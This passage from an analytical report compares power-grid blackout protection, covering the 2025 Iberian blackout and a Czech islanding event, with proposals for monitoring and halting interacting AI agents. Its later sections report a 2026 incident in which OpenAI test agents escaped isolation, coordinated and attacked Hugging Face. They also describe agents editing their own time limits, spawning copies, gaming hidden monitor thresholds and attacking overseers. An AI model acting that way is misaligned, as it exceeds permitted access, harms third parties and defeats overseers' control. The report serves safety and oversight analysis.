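The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the grid lost about 100 Mvar of absorption just as its voltage was rising. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels tripped on high voltage.

At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay tripped a transformer near Granada, which disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation. These plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar. The reactive power formula for a transmission line gives a rough idea of what such a loss does:

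ΔV ≈ X × ΔQ / V

If the rest of the grid, seen from that substation, had a reactance of 20 ohms (an invented figure), losing 165 Mvar of absorption would raise the voltage by about 8 kV. The lines that had carried the 355 MW were also more lightly loaded, so they consumed less reactive power, and voltage rose further. Overvoltage relays then disconnected other plants, and the grid lost the reactive power absorption of those plants too.

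| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | The alternating-current link to Morocco trips on low frequency |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
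| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |

When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, well within limits. Overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant's own network, which can be too high even when the transmission grid's voltage is normal. The panel also found relays with thresholds below the required values, and some that tripped at once where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. It could not establish why most of the 928 MW tripped.

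*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) points out that the high voltage stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance reached the whole continental grid. Relays disconnected the lines to France because the two sides had fallen out of step, which kept the blackout from spreading. Apart from a small area of southern France, the rest of Europe kept its power. The direct-current link, still set to constant power, carried electricity out of Spain until the end.

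The panel simulated the event with much higher inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism. Low inertia had been an early suspected cause of the blackout.

### Load shedding under overvoltage

At 12:33:19 frequency was falling fast because Spain had lost so much generation. Disconnecting customers reduced the shortage of active power, as intended. But most customers also absorb reactive power, and their demand loads the lines that serve them. If a stage of load shedding disconnects 1,000 MW of demand that absorbs 200 Mvar, frequency falls more slowly, but voltage rises, much as it did after the loss of the Granada plants. The higher voltage trips more generators, and frequency falls faster again.

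The Spanish government's June 2025 news release, as translated in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, said only that load shedding "may have even contributed" to the voltage surge. Bialek states as fact that it made the overvoltage worse, but adds that, according to the investigation, blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

In its briefing, the panel says only that load shedding could not stop a blackout of this kind. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's full report found that overvoltage was already widespread before the disconnections began. Red Eléctrica, the system operator, states in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that load shedding on the transmission grid worked correctly, but that the company lacked the information to assess what happened on local networks.

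The physics supports Bialek on the direction of the effect, though none of these accounts gives its size. Load shedding probably sped up the collapse, but the timing suggests that it was not decisive. By the time the first customers lost power, voltage in the south had been rising sharply since 12:33:18 and the cascade had already removed more than 2,500 MW of generation.

Disconnecting customers was the wrong response, but the relays had no better action available. When voltage is high and frequency is falling, a grid needs equipment that absorbs reactive power without taking away active power. Reactors do this, but in Spain operators switched them manually.

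### Controls that were too slow or did not respond

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because deciding on and carrying out each manual switching operation takes time. They had disconnected some of these reactors only minutes earlier, during the oscillations. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts continuously, such as generators with voltage regulators, could have limited the voltage rise.

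Spain's conventional plants had such regulators, but several of them absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The rule required a plant's reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. It set no deadline for reacting, and plants faced no financial penalty for missing the reference value. A plant could therefore comply while missing it for 15 minutes in every hour, far longer than the roughly 90 seconds the collapse took.

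Spain also let its grid run closer to the voltage at which generators could disconnect than its neighbours did. The usual European range for a 400 kV grid is 380 to 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At the Spanish limit, the margin was therefore 5 kV or zero, compared with 15 to 20 kV under a 420 kV limit.

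Conditions in Portugal were similar, but the upper voltage limit there was 420 kV, and renewable plants above 1 MW helped control voltage. No generator in Portugal tripped before 12:33:18.

Simulations support the view that fixed power factor mattered a great deal. Albustami and Taha simulated overvoltage cascades on four standard model grids. In the worst case on each of three grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants tripped when they ran at fixed power factor, compared with 2, 0 and 1 when they adjusted their reactive power to the voltage. The fourth grid, which had few renewable plants, had no cascade with either method. The grids were models and the relay settings were assumed, so the size of the improvement on the Spanish grid is uncertain.

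### What people could see, and when they could act

In the week before the blackout, on April 22 and 24, voltage at a substation in the western region of Extremadura rose and fell by tens of kilovolts within a few minutes. The Spanish government's committee recorded that some companies also reported problems in January and March. On April 28, voltage became more variable from 9:00, and the swings grew from 10:30. But it apparently stayed within the wide Spanish limits until 12:30, so a check against those limits would have shown nothing wrong.

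Rouco measured how fast voltage was changing, which clearly distinguished the disturbed days from a normal day in May. But he chose the measure after the blackout, and four days are too few to show how often it would give a false alarm.

The European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a passage from the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). On April 28 Spain's voltage was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds before it collapsed, which was too short to count. The oscillations met none of the scale's criteria either.

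Control-room operators largely could not see two other warning signs, the voltage at each plant's overvoltage relay and the tripping of rooftop solar panels, because they monitor voltage on the transmission grid. Albustami and Taha tested how much measurements from inside the plants matter, using 185 possible events on their four model grids. Their software could certify 110 of the events as safe from further trips when it had these measurements, but none when it had only transmission measurements, because it could not determine how close 98% of the plants were to tripping.

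Operators needed to act before 12:32. After the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica asked for another conventional plant to help control voltage, but the plant could not start before the collapse. Only 78 seconds passed between the first fall in renewable output and the last of the three large trips, too little time for anyone to diagnose the problem and switch reactors.

Rouco estimated how much an earlier decision could have changed. He calculated how much generation the grid could lose at one southern substation, Carmona, before voltage ran away:

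| Conditions at 12:30 | Margin at Carmona |
|---|---|
| As they were | 1,268 MW |
| With the plants that ran on April 30, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |
| Without the line and reactor switching after 12:00 | 2,964 MW |

He counts 1,635 MW lost in the three large trips, which exceeds the first margin but not the other two. The last row does not account for the risk that, without the switching, the oscillations would have continued or grown. Running more gas-fired units would not have carried this risk, and according to Rouco, gas-fired units in Andalusia also help damp the slower oscillation. But someone would have had to schedule the extra units well in advance.

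### The dispute over responsibility

The main parties published their accounts within five months, and each had something at stake. The government's committee reported on June 17, 2025, and Red Eléctrica a day later. Rouco and two colleagues wrote a report for Endesa and Iberdrola, which own many of Spain's power plants, and its summary came out in September.

Red Eléctrica blamed the generators. It said that some plants had disconnected while voltage was still within the permitted range, and that conventional plants had not absorbed the reactive power they were required to. It argued that it had scheduled enough plants, on the assumption that they would all follow the rules.

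Rouco concluded the opposite, blaming a lack of conventional generation with voltage control in the south and centre. The government's committee counted 11 thermal units running at 12:30, fewer than on any other day of the year. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also describes the number of large voltage-regulating generators as the lowest in recent years, but it could not tell whether Spain had met its own minimum that day.

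According to the government's news release, some plants had apparently disconnected improperly, before voltage passed the legal threshold, while others disconnected afterwards to protect their equipment. The committee depended on companies to provide data voluntarily. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* records that the committee asked 67 companies for permission to publish, and that only one allowed it to release proprietary data.

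ENTSO-E's panel also had trouble getting data. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Portuguese and French companies delivered their records on time, but some Spanish records were still missing when the panel published its factual report in October 2025.

The panel assigned no legal responsibility, and its findings support part of each side's case. Plants did trip too early and absorb too little, as Red Eléctrica said. But an operator that schedules few plants and assumes all of them will perform has no margin if some do not. Albustami and Taha read the panel's report as showing that Red Eléctrica also had no real-time check on whether the plants were performing.

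Independent analysts put more weight on the rules. Bialek argues that Spain built renewable plants quickly but paid too little attention to adapting how it ran the grid. The plants' inverters could have helped to control voltage, as they do in Portugal and Great Britain, but Spain did not use this ability. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change, which would make the regulator partly responsible.

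In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for suspected "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the large generating companies for suspected "serious" ones. Bialek reported no outcome by August.

Renewable energy became part of the political argument. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel's findings support him, in that the same renewable plants could have steadied the voltage under different rules. The findings also show that a grid needs those rules when few conventional plants are running.

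### Whether the blackout was foreseeable

Red Eléctrica called the event a series of circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 rule. This is true if each trip counts as a separate failure, but the later trips depended on the earlier ones, and N-1 is meant to stop a single loss from causing others. Rouco notes that Spanish procedures require the grid to survive losing 3,000 MW of generation after a short circuit, nearly twice the loss he counts in the three trips. But a short circuit lowers voltage, so passing that test is weak evidence that a grid can survive such a loss when its voltage is already high.

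Ordinary contingency analysis would probably have missed the danger too, because it does not include the overvoltage relays inside power plants.

Albustami and Taha think the exact course of events would have been hard to predict, but they consider the mechanism visible in advance. Fixed power factor, manual reactors, narrow margins and underperforming plants were all in place before April 28. Bialek likewise says in one of his presentations, *Iberian blackout*, that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", although in his paper he calls the interaction between the oscillations and voltage unexpected. UKERC concludes that the conditions were challenging but should have been manageable.

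These judgments may reflect hindsight, since no cascade of this kind had blacked out a European grid before. Albustami and Taha also tested their warning software on a model they had built to reproduce the blackout. Just before renewable output fell, the software flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous, including all 33 that led to further trips in a full simulation. Operators would have learned from it that the grid was fragile, but not which event to expect.

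The argument that people should have foreseen the mechanism is still stronger. Red Eléctrica had asked for a change to the rule on renewable plants, and voltage had behaved strangely twice in the previous week. Power Magazine also reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. The report on that incident had already recommended plans for more voltage support.

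### The Czech island of 4 July 2025

Load shedding failed for a different reason in the Czech Republic ten weeks later. On July 4 a 400 kV line tripped after one of its wires broke. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly, which overloaded other lines. A 220 kV line disconnected, and then the area's two remaining connections tripped. ENTSO-E reports that the isolated area was so short of generation that load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the area collapsed immediately.

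In this case, the relays responded to the right problem, but the shortage was too large. Suppose an area is importing 60% of its power when it loses its connections, and its load-shedding relays can disconnect 42% of demand, in six stages of 7%. Even if every stage works, the area is short by 18% of its original demand. The relays may also not have time to finish. If the area's stored energy equals five seconds of demand, a 60% shortage lowers the frequency of a 50 Hz grid by 3 Hz per second. Frequency then falls from 49.0 to 48.0 Hz, the full range over which the stages trigger, in a third of a second if nothing slows it.

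Disconnecting more customers would have limited benefit, because an area that sheds 60% of its demand has already blacked out most of its customers. Planners can do more by keeping enough generation running inside such an area or by making it less likely to lose all its connections.

### Changes to the defence plans

The panel recommended that grid operators revise their defence plans to detect rapid changes in voltage and respond before generators start to trip. It also wanted load shedding to account for rooftop solar panels. Relays could check the direction of power flow and leave a district connected if it is exporting power. The panel said operators should be able to see power flows and local generation in real time, down to individual distribution lines, and should practise emergencies with local network companies and generators.

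Other recommendations aim to prevent an overvoltage cascade. They include switching renewable plants from fixed power factor to voltage control, automating shunt reactors, checking relay settings and applying the 420 kV limit in Spain.

Albustami and Taha's simulations suggest that this second group matters more. On three of their model grids, 60 events raised voltage enough to reach a plant's relay threshold. Fast automatic controls could prevent the resulting trips within the first second in 34 of them. In most of the others, voltage passed the threshold before any control could act. In one case, voltage crossed it in 5 milliseconds, while the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to start. A wider margin between normal voltage and the relay settings can help in such cases, but a quicker defence plan cannot.

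Automatic reactors can also switch at the wrong moment. During the oscillations on April 28, operators disconnected reactors because voltage was too low, but less than half an hour later it was too high. A scheme that responded to every brief peak might have connected reactors while operators were disconnecting them. Its designers would have to choose a delay long enough to avoid responding to such swings but short enough to act before generators trip.

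The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no role in checking whether anyone follows them. Spain has moved furthest on voltage control. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to regulate voltage, and further rules followed in 2026. It has also changed the minimum number of gas-fired units it keeps running in Andalusia. Bialek's August 2026 account of the reforms mentions no change to load shedding.

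In April 2026, another ENTSO-E panel found that overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

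## Proposals to monitor and halt interacting AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Grid operators revise their defence plans after large blackouts, but people designing similar rules for AI agents have had far fewer failures to learn from. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) noted that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies worried about their reputations rarely publicise such failures. In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the proposals below predate that incident.

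### A circuit breaker for a market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a network of specialised agents could develop abilities that none of its members has alone. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, propose keeping such agents inside a controlled market where they trade services with one another. One of the market's safeguards is an agent circuit breaker, which can slow or halt activity automatically:

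| Part of the design | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Volatility; a rapid rise in transactions between agents; one group taking an unusual share of resources; the rate at which agents create new tools |
| Local response | Higher transaction costs, or rate limits (caps on requests per minute), for particular agents or parts of the market |
| General response | A pause of all non-essential agent activity |
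| Restart | The system passes the anomaly on for analysis; full operation resumes once it has been classified and, if necessary, contained |

A second set of triggers covers signs of growing capability, such as one agent creating many new agents or a sudden jump in success on test tasks. The market would respond by quarantining the agents involved and capping their resources. In an emergency, it could also disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

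Halting a network of agents is harder than halting one agent, because an agent may have delegated part of its work to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task, so that a stop order reaches all of them. They also want a safe way to resume if the halt proves unnecessary.

The paper sets no numerical thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agents in a market normally make an average of 100 transactions a minute, at random times. Chance variation would then trip a threshold of 150 about once a year. Real traffic comes in bursts, so false halts would be more common. If a runaway process doubled the traffic every 30 minutes, traffic would reach the threshold after about 18 minutes. But a group of agents that deliberately held traffic at 140 would never reach it.

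Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, and recommend thresholds that change over time and are hidden from the agents. The people supervising the market would still need to know the thresholds. Otherwise, an automatic halt could surprise them, as the San Onofre scheme surprised California's grid operators in 2011.

The breaker is one part of a four-layer design: market rules, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The paper says the layers together would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Voting among relay channels depends on the same assumption.

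This design is for a future large network. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of its measures as not yet fully developed, and they do not test the breaker.

The electrical term "circuit breaker" came to this paper through finance, where stock exchanges use it for rules that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. In the United States, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the trading day usually stops all trading for 15 minutes. The proposed charge on transactions between agents also comes from finance, where economists have suggested small taxes to discourage very rapid trading. Rate limits come from software engineering.

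### How groups of agents can fail

A breaker must be designed to detect particular failures, and several catalogues list candidates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely, including network effects and destabilising dynamics. One of its case studies covers falsehoods and bias that spread as information passes through a network of AI systems. Another covers unprompted attacks by agents on the agents overseeing them, which is a reason not to rely on an AI monitor alone.

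Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, consider agents that all belong to one organisation. They describe six ways such a group can fail even if each agent seems safe by itself:

- One agent's mistake spreads because the others build on it.
- Agents misunderstand each other.
- Agents built on the same model share its blind spots.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors by agreeing too readily.
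- Agents misjudge what the others know or intend.
- Agents with different targets work against each other.

In one example of a spreading mistake, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. The last three agents do their jobs correctly with the number they receive. A check for orders ten times larger than usual would catch this error but would miss a forecast that was wrong by 20%.

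Reid and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by inserting the error into a simulation and measuring how much money it costs by the end of the chain. They also suggest giving the resulting plans to a human manager and timing how long the manager takes to trace the problem to its source. They generally advise controlling agents' actions rather than their reasoning, for example by requiring human approval for payments.

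Agents also have to be unable to alter the controls. Reid and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' account of The AI Scientist, an agent that designs and runs its own experiments. When some of its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit by editing the code. In another run, it kept launching new copies of its own program until someone intervened.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use a power grid as a setting. Their scenario places AI agents throughout a hierarchical smart grid, in which software helps to manage and trade electricity. It examines four patterns:

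- trading agents that copy each other and make prices volatile
- agents that keep prices high without an explicit agreement
- chaotic prices caused by different kinds of agents reacting to each other
- agents that develop their own ways of communicating

Three of the four concern the electricity market rather than currents, voltages or relays. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show that a failure is conceivable but not how likely it is.

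These works do not take their safeguards from power grids. Tomašev and colleagues borrow mainly from markets, and Reid and colleagues from the way organisations manage risk and staff. Reid and colleagues do include an invented power cut, but they use it to illustrate a misunderstanding between agents, not a method of protection. One agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail, another announces that power is back, and customers overload the substation by switching everything on. Darius and colleagues take the term "systemic risk" from finance and caution that risks depend on their domain, so a pattern found in one may not occur in another.

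### Experiments on how errors spread

Several experiments follow errors through small groups of language-model agents. *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026) inserts a known error and records which agents carry it at each step. *Hallucination Cascade* (June 2026) splits each agent's answer into separate claims and scores how unsupported each claim is, to see whether false statements grow or fade along a chain of agents. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (August 2026) contaminates the first of four agents and tests whether checks between agents keep the contamination from reaching the last.

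| Experiment | Agents | Main measure | Possible containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Spark to Fire* | Several frameworks, each with its own group of agents | Share of agents that end up carrying the error | Agents review their own messages; a monitor reads messages between agents; rules limit who can pass work to whom |
| *Hallucination Cascade* | Chains of two or three, with 250 runs of each | Hallucination score from 0 to 1 | Later agents correct earlier ones |
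| *Persistent Semantic Entities* | A chain of four, with 100 runs per condition | How often the final output is contaminated | No checks, or one of two kinds of check at every handover |

The four-agent experiment has three handovers, and the benefit of checking each one depends on whether the checks fail independently. If each check misses 40% of contaminated messages and the misses are independent, 0.4³, or about 6%, get through all three. If all the checks miss the same messages, 40% get through, the same as with a single check.

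All four agents in that experiment use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions, so the results may not apply to groups that mix models. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu on debates between language models, which found that similar models can settle on the majority view and that adding identical agents can strengthen a shared misconception.

With only 100 runs, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The experiment could reliably detect the effect of a check that halves the contamination, but could easily miss a reduction of a tenth.

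A chain of four does not show how an error would spread through thousands of agents that can all contact each other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), from September, treats that problem as an epidemic with mutation, contagion and recovery. The simplest epidemic model shows why detection time matters. Suppose each affected agent misleads others at a rate of β per hour while most are still unaffected, and remains affected for D hours until a monitor finds and resets it. The number of others it misleads is then

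R = β × D

If R is below 1, the error dies out, as in the branching model of blackouts. If R is above 1 and agents can be misled again, the share of agents affected settles at 1 − 1/R. With β = 2 per hour and D = 2 hours, R is 4 and 75% of agents are affected at any time. To eliminate the error, the monitor would have to find affected agents within 30 minutes on average. A monitor that took an hour would leave half of all agents affected.

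Real agents may spread an error much faster or slower than this, and one agent may reach hundreds of others through a shared file. The model also assumes that the monitor detects the error. Checks on individual messages lower β, while finding and resetting agents shortens D. A general pause should stop the spread altogether, but the experiment with checks at handovers did not test a pause. Such a test would need a large group of agents and would have to count unnecessary pauses as well as missed errors.

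### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that people had noticed related activity several weeks earlier:

| Date | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
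| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access by an agent | Similar activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff, who traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert followed an outage of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked credentials; testing resumed on July 7 |
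| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

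OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. His timeline puts OpenAI's first contact on July 16, a day earlier than the company's report does. OpenAI issued its public statement on July 21.

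The agents worked much faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that more than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first message on the evening of July 8. By the end of July 13, it found, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of roughly nine a minute. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

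Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13, an average of about one every 25 seconds over five full days. Willison reports that the main advance through Hugging Face's systems took less than 13 hours. Nine days passed before OpenAI made the connection, more than 16 times as long.

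Analysing the records also took time. Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced AI models for this, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record, a security news site.

By the time OpenAI made the connection, it was too late to prevent the attack by stopping the agents. Many of their runs had ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. After July 20, OpenAI needed several days to shut everything down. It reported all work with the model family shut down by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

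OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, the first two weeks before the attack, whereas the alarms in the Ohio control room had failed in 2003. The staff investigated both alerts and found part of the problem, but did not recognise how serious it was. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the importance of the messages between agents at the time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

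The evidence on detection comes mainly from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the official scope as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from July 7 or later. METR's figures are estimates because it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

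### Monitoring since the incident

OpenAI monitored some of its agents before July 2026, mostly those writing code inside the company. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors examine single actions, sequences of actions and, where available, the model's written reasoning. They look for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security controls.

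OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require them to show that it was safe to continue.

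If each step takes its full 30 minutes, an hour passes between detection and the decision to pause. At the average pace of July 8 to 13, the agents would send about 560 messages in that time. If "a few hours" means three, growth from one agent to 50 means the number doubled about every 32 minutes. At that rate, if a monitor detected the problem when ten agents were involved, nearly 40 would be involved by the time of the pause. A one-hour delay is far better than one of nine days, but it still depends on people answering the page and on the stop order reaching every agent.

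OpenAI is working on both of those problems. It is building a system that would automatically end a test if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. This system would be an agent circuit breaker in the sense used here. Another new tool would let staff halt all work of a particular kind, such as every run of one test or every agent of one type.

It is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work. FirstEnergy's staff did not run this kind of test on their alarms in 2003.

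A rule that favours pausing will cause more unnecessary pauses. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have to investigate 100 false alerts a day, each within 30 minutes. They might then dismiss alerts too quickly, or the company might raise the alert threshold and miss more real problems.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor.

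OpenAI offers customers a different check in Codex, its coding agent. Before the agent carries out an action that needs special permission, a second model reviews it and, if it is risky, either blocks it or refers it to the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The review acts earlier than a monitor that raises an alarm afterwards, but a model that reviews one agent's actions at a time may miss a pattern visible only across hundreds of agents.

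OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may order a pause or approve a restart. Its description suggests that both the triggers for acting and the authority to act needed clarifying, whereas Consolidated Edison's operator in 1965 had the authority and lacked only the trigger.

### Reporting incidents to others

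Legislators have mainly addressed reporting after an incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's public statement came 13 days after the agents' first message on July 8. A 15-day deadline is too slow to help other companies contain an incident, though it can help them learn from it.

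Tomašev and colleagues propose shared hubs for information about incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to approved people and monitoring systems so that attackers cannot exploit the contents. In July 2026, Hugging Face instead published a notice, OpenAI read the notice as a company that might be a victim, and a later exchange about credentials revealed the connection. If the two companies had been able to compare technical details privately on July 16, they might have found the connection several days sooner.

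METR wants outside researchers to investigate what caused such incidents as well as what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wants answered: which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned corrections would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. ENTSO-E's panel similarly published a factual report on the Iberian blackout before its final report.

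## Which conditions of grid protection hold for AI agents

Investigators of a blackout can check their account against equations that engineers knew before the lights went out. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had nothing comparable. This matters for prevention too, because automatic protection on a grid depends on seven conditions, most of which involve knowing in advance how trouble will develop:

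- a shared quantity that reveals stress, as frequency does
- a validated model of how failures spread
- thresholds tied to known harm
- a halting action with predictable effects
- protection that acts faster than the cascade
- authority over equipment with many owners
- components that do not adapt to the protection

The main proposals for agents do not draw on grid practice, so whether a condition holds for agents has to be inferred from separate evidence about grids and agents. The last condition may not hold, because a capable AI agent, unlike a power line fitted with a relay, might change its behaviour in response to the protection.

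### A signal that everyone can read

Grid frequency is a naturally occurring warning signal that a relay anywhere in the synchronous area can measure. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) records a large loss of generation and load around Wyoming and South Dakota in late 2025. The loss disturbed the western grid's frequency for 12 minutes, with readings between 59.83 and 60.08 Hz.

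When something goes wrong among AI agents, no physical law forces a measurable quantity to change. The indicators that Tomašev and colleagues propose, such as the transaction rate, are counts that somebody has to define, collect and interpret. A burst of messages could come from a runaway process or from normal heavy use, and an agent that passes on a wrong number may cause no burst at all.

Collecting the counts is also difficult outside a single company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven had stable, published identifiers and network addresses that would let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. *Looking Forward* (2025) lists shared monitoring across the layers of an AI system as an open research problem. *CASPIAN* (2026) adds that existing methods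 mostly examine attack outcomes, odd individual messages or the fixed pattern of connections, and do not track attacks as they spread.

Markets offer the best counterexample, because all traders see the same prices. But prices can spread a disturbance as well as reveal it. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), agents that sell on one fake headline start a crash, and some agents sell because prices are falling. Grid equipment also responds to a shared signal, frequency, but governors and load shedding push the frequency back towards normal.

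Even frequency shows only one kind of stress, and it gave no warning of the rising voltage in Spain. This suggests that an agent system would need several signals, each chosen for a particular kind of failure. No single number is likely to measure the health of the whole system.

### Predicting the spread and setting a limit

FERC and NERC could simulate four versions of the S Line scheme's behaviour in 2011 because the physics of power flow is well understood. Engineers still have to compare their models with recordings, as the western outage of 1996 showed, but they know which equations to correct.

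Research on agents has so far identified risk factors. *CASPIAN* names three from earlier work: error amplification, the pattern of connections, and a group's tendency to stick to a conclusion it has reached. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which covers medical agents, argues that resistance to cascades depends more on how agents are connected than on each agent's accuracy. It cites work in which designs with a shared information pool were the most vulnerable, while decentralised ones absorbed local errors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses a branching process, as blackout researchers do, to work out when one compromised agent can start an outbreak.

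This helps a designer choose a safer layout, but unlike an arming table for generators, it does not let an engineer calculate whether halting two particular agents will stop a particular cascade.

AI agents are easier to experiment on than power grids. Grid operators cannot cause a blackout to test a relay setting, but a company can copy a group of agents, insert an error and run the group a thousand times. An outcome with a 1% chance would appear in about ten of those runs. The results would go out of date quickly, though, because a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year, while a power line's reactance stays much the same. This suggests that companies could probably build useful models of how their own agents behave but would have to keep revalidating them.

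Thresholds are a bigger problem. A grid's limits correspond to damage, such as a hot line sagging into a tree or turbine blades vibrating at low frequency, but an agent sending 150 messages a minute does no damage in itself. Thresholds for agents make most sense where the monitor measures harm directly, such as money spent or records deleted. Financial markets already have pre-trade limits and kill switches of this kind. A limit that exists only inside the language model may fail along with it, but according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, none of the academic schemes for trading agents describes pre-trade limits or kill switches outside the model.

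Settings with a physical basis can also be wrong. Incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 misoperations of protective equipment that WECC recorded in the last quarter of 2025, more than any other cause.

### How many halts would be false

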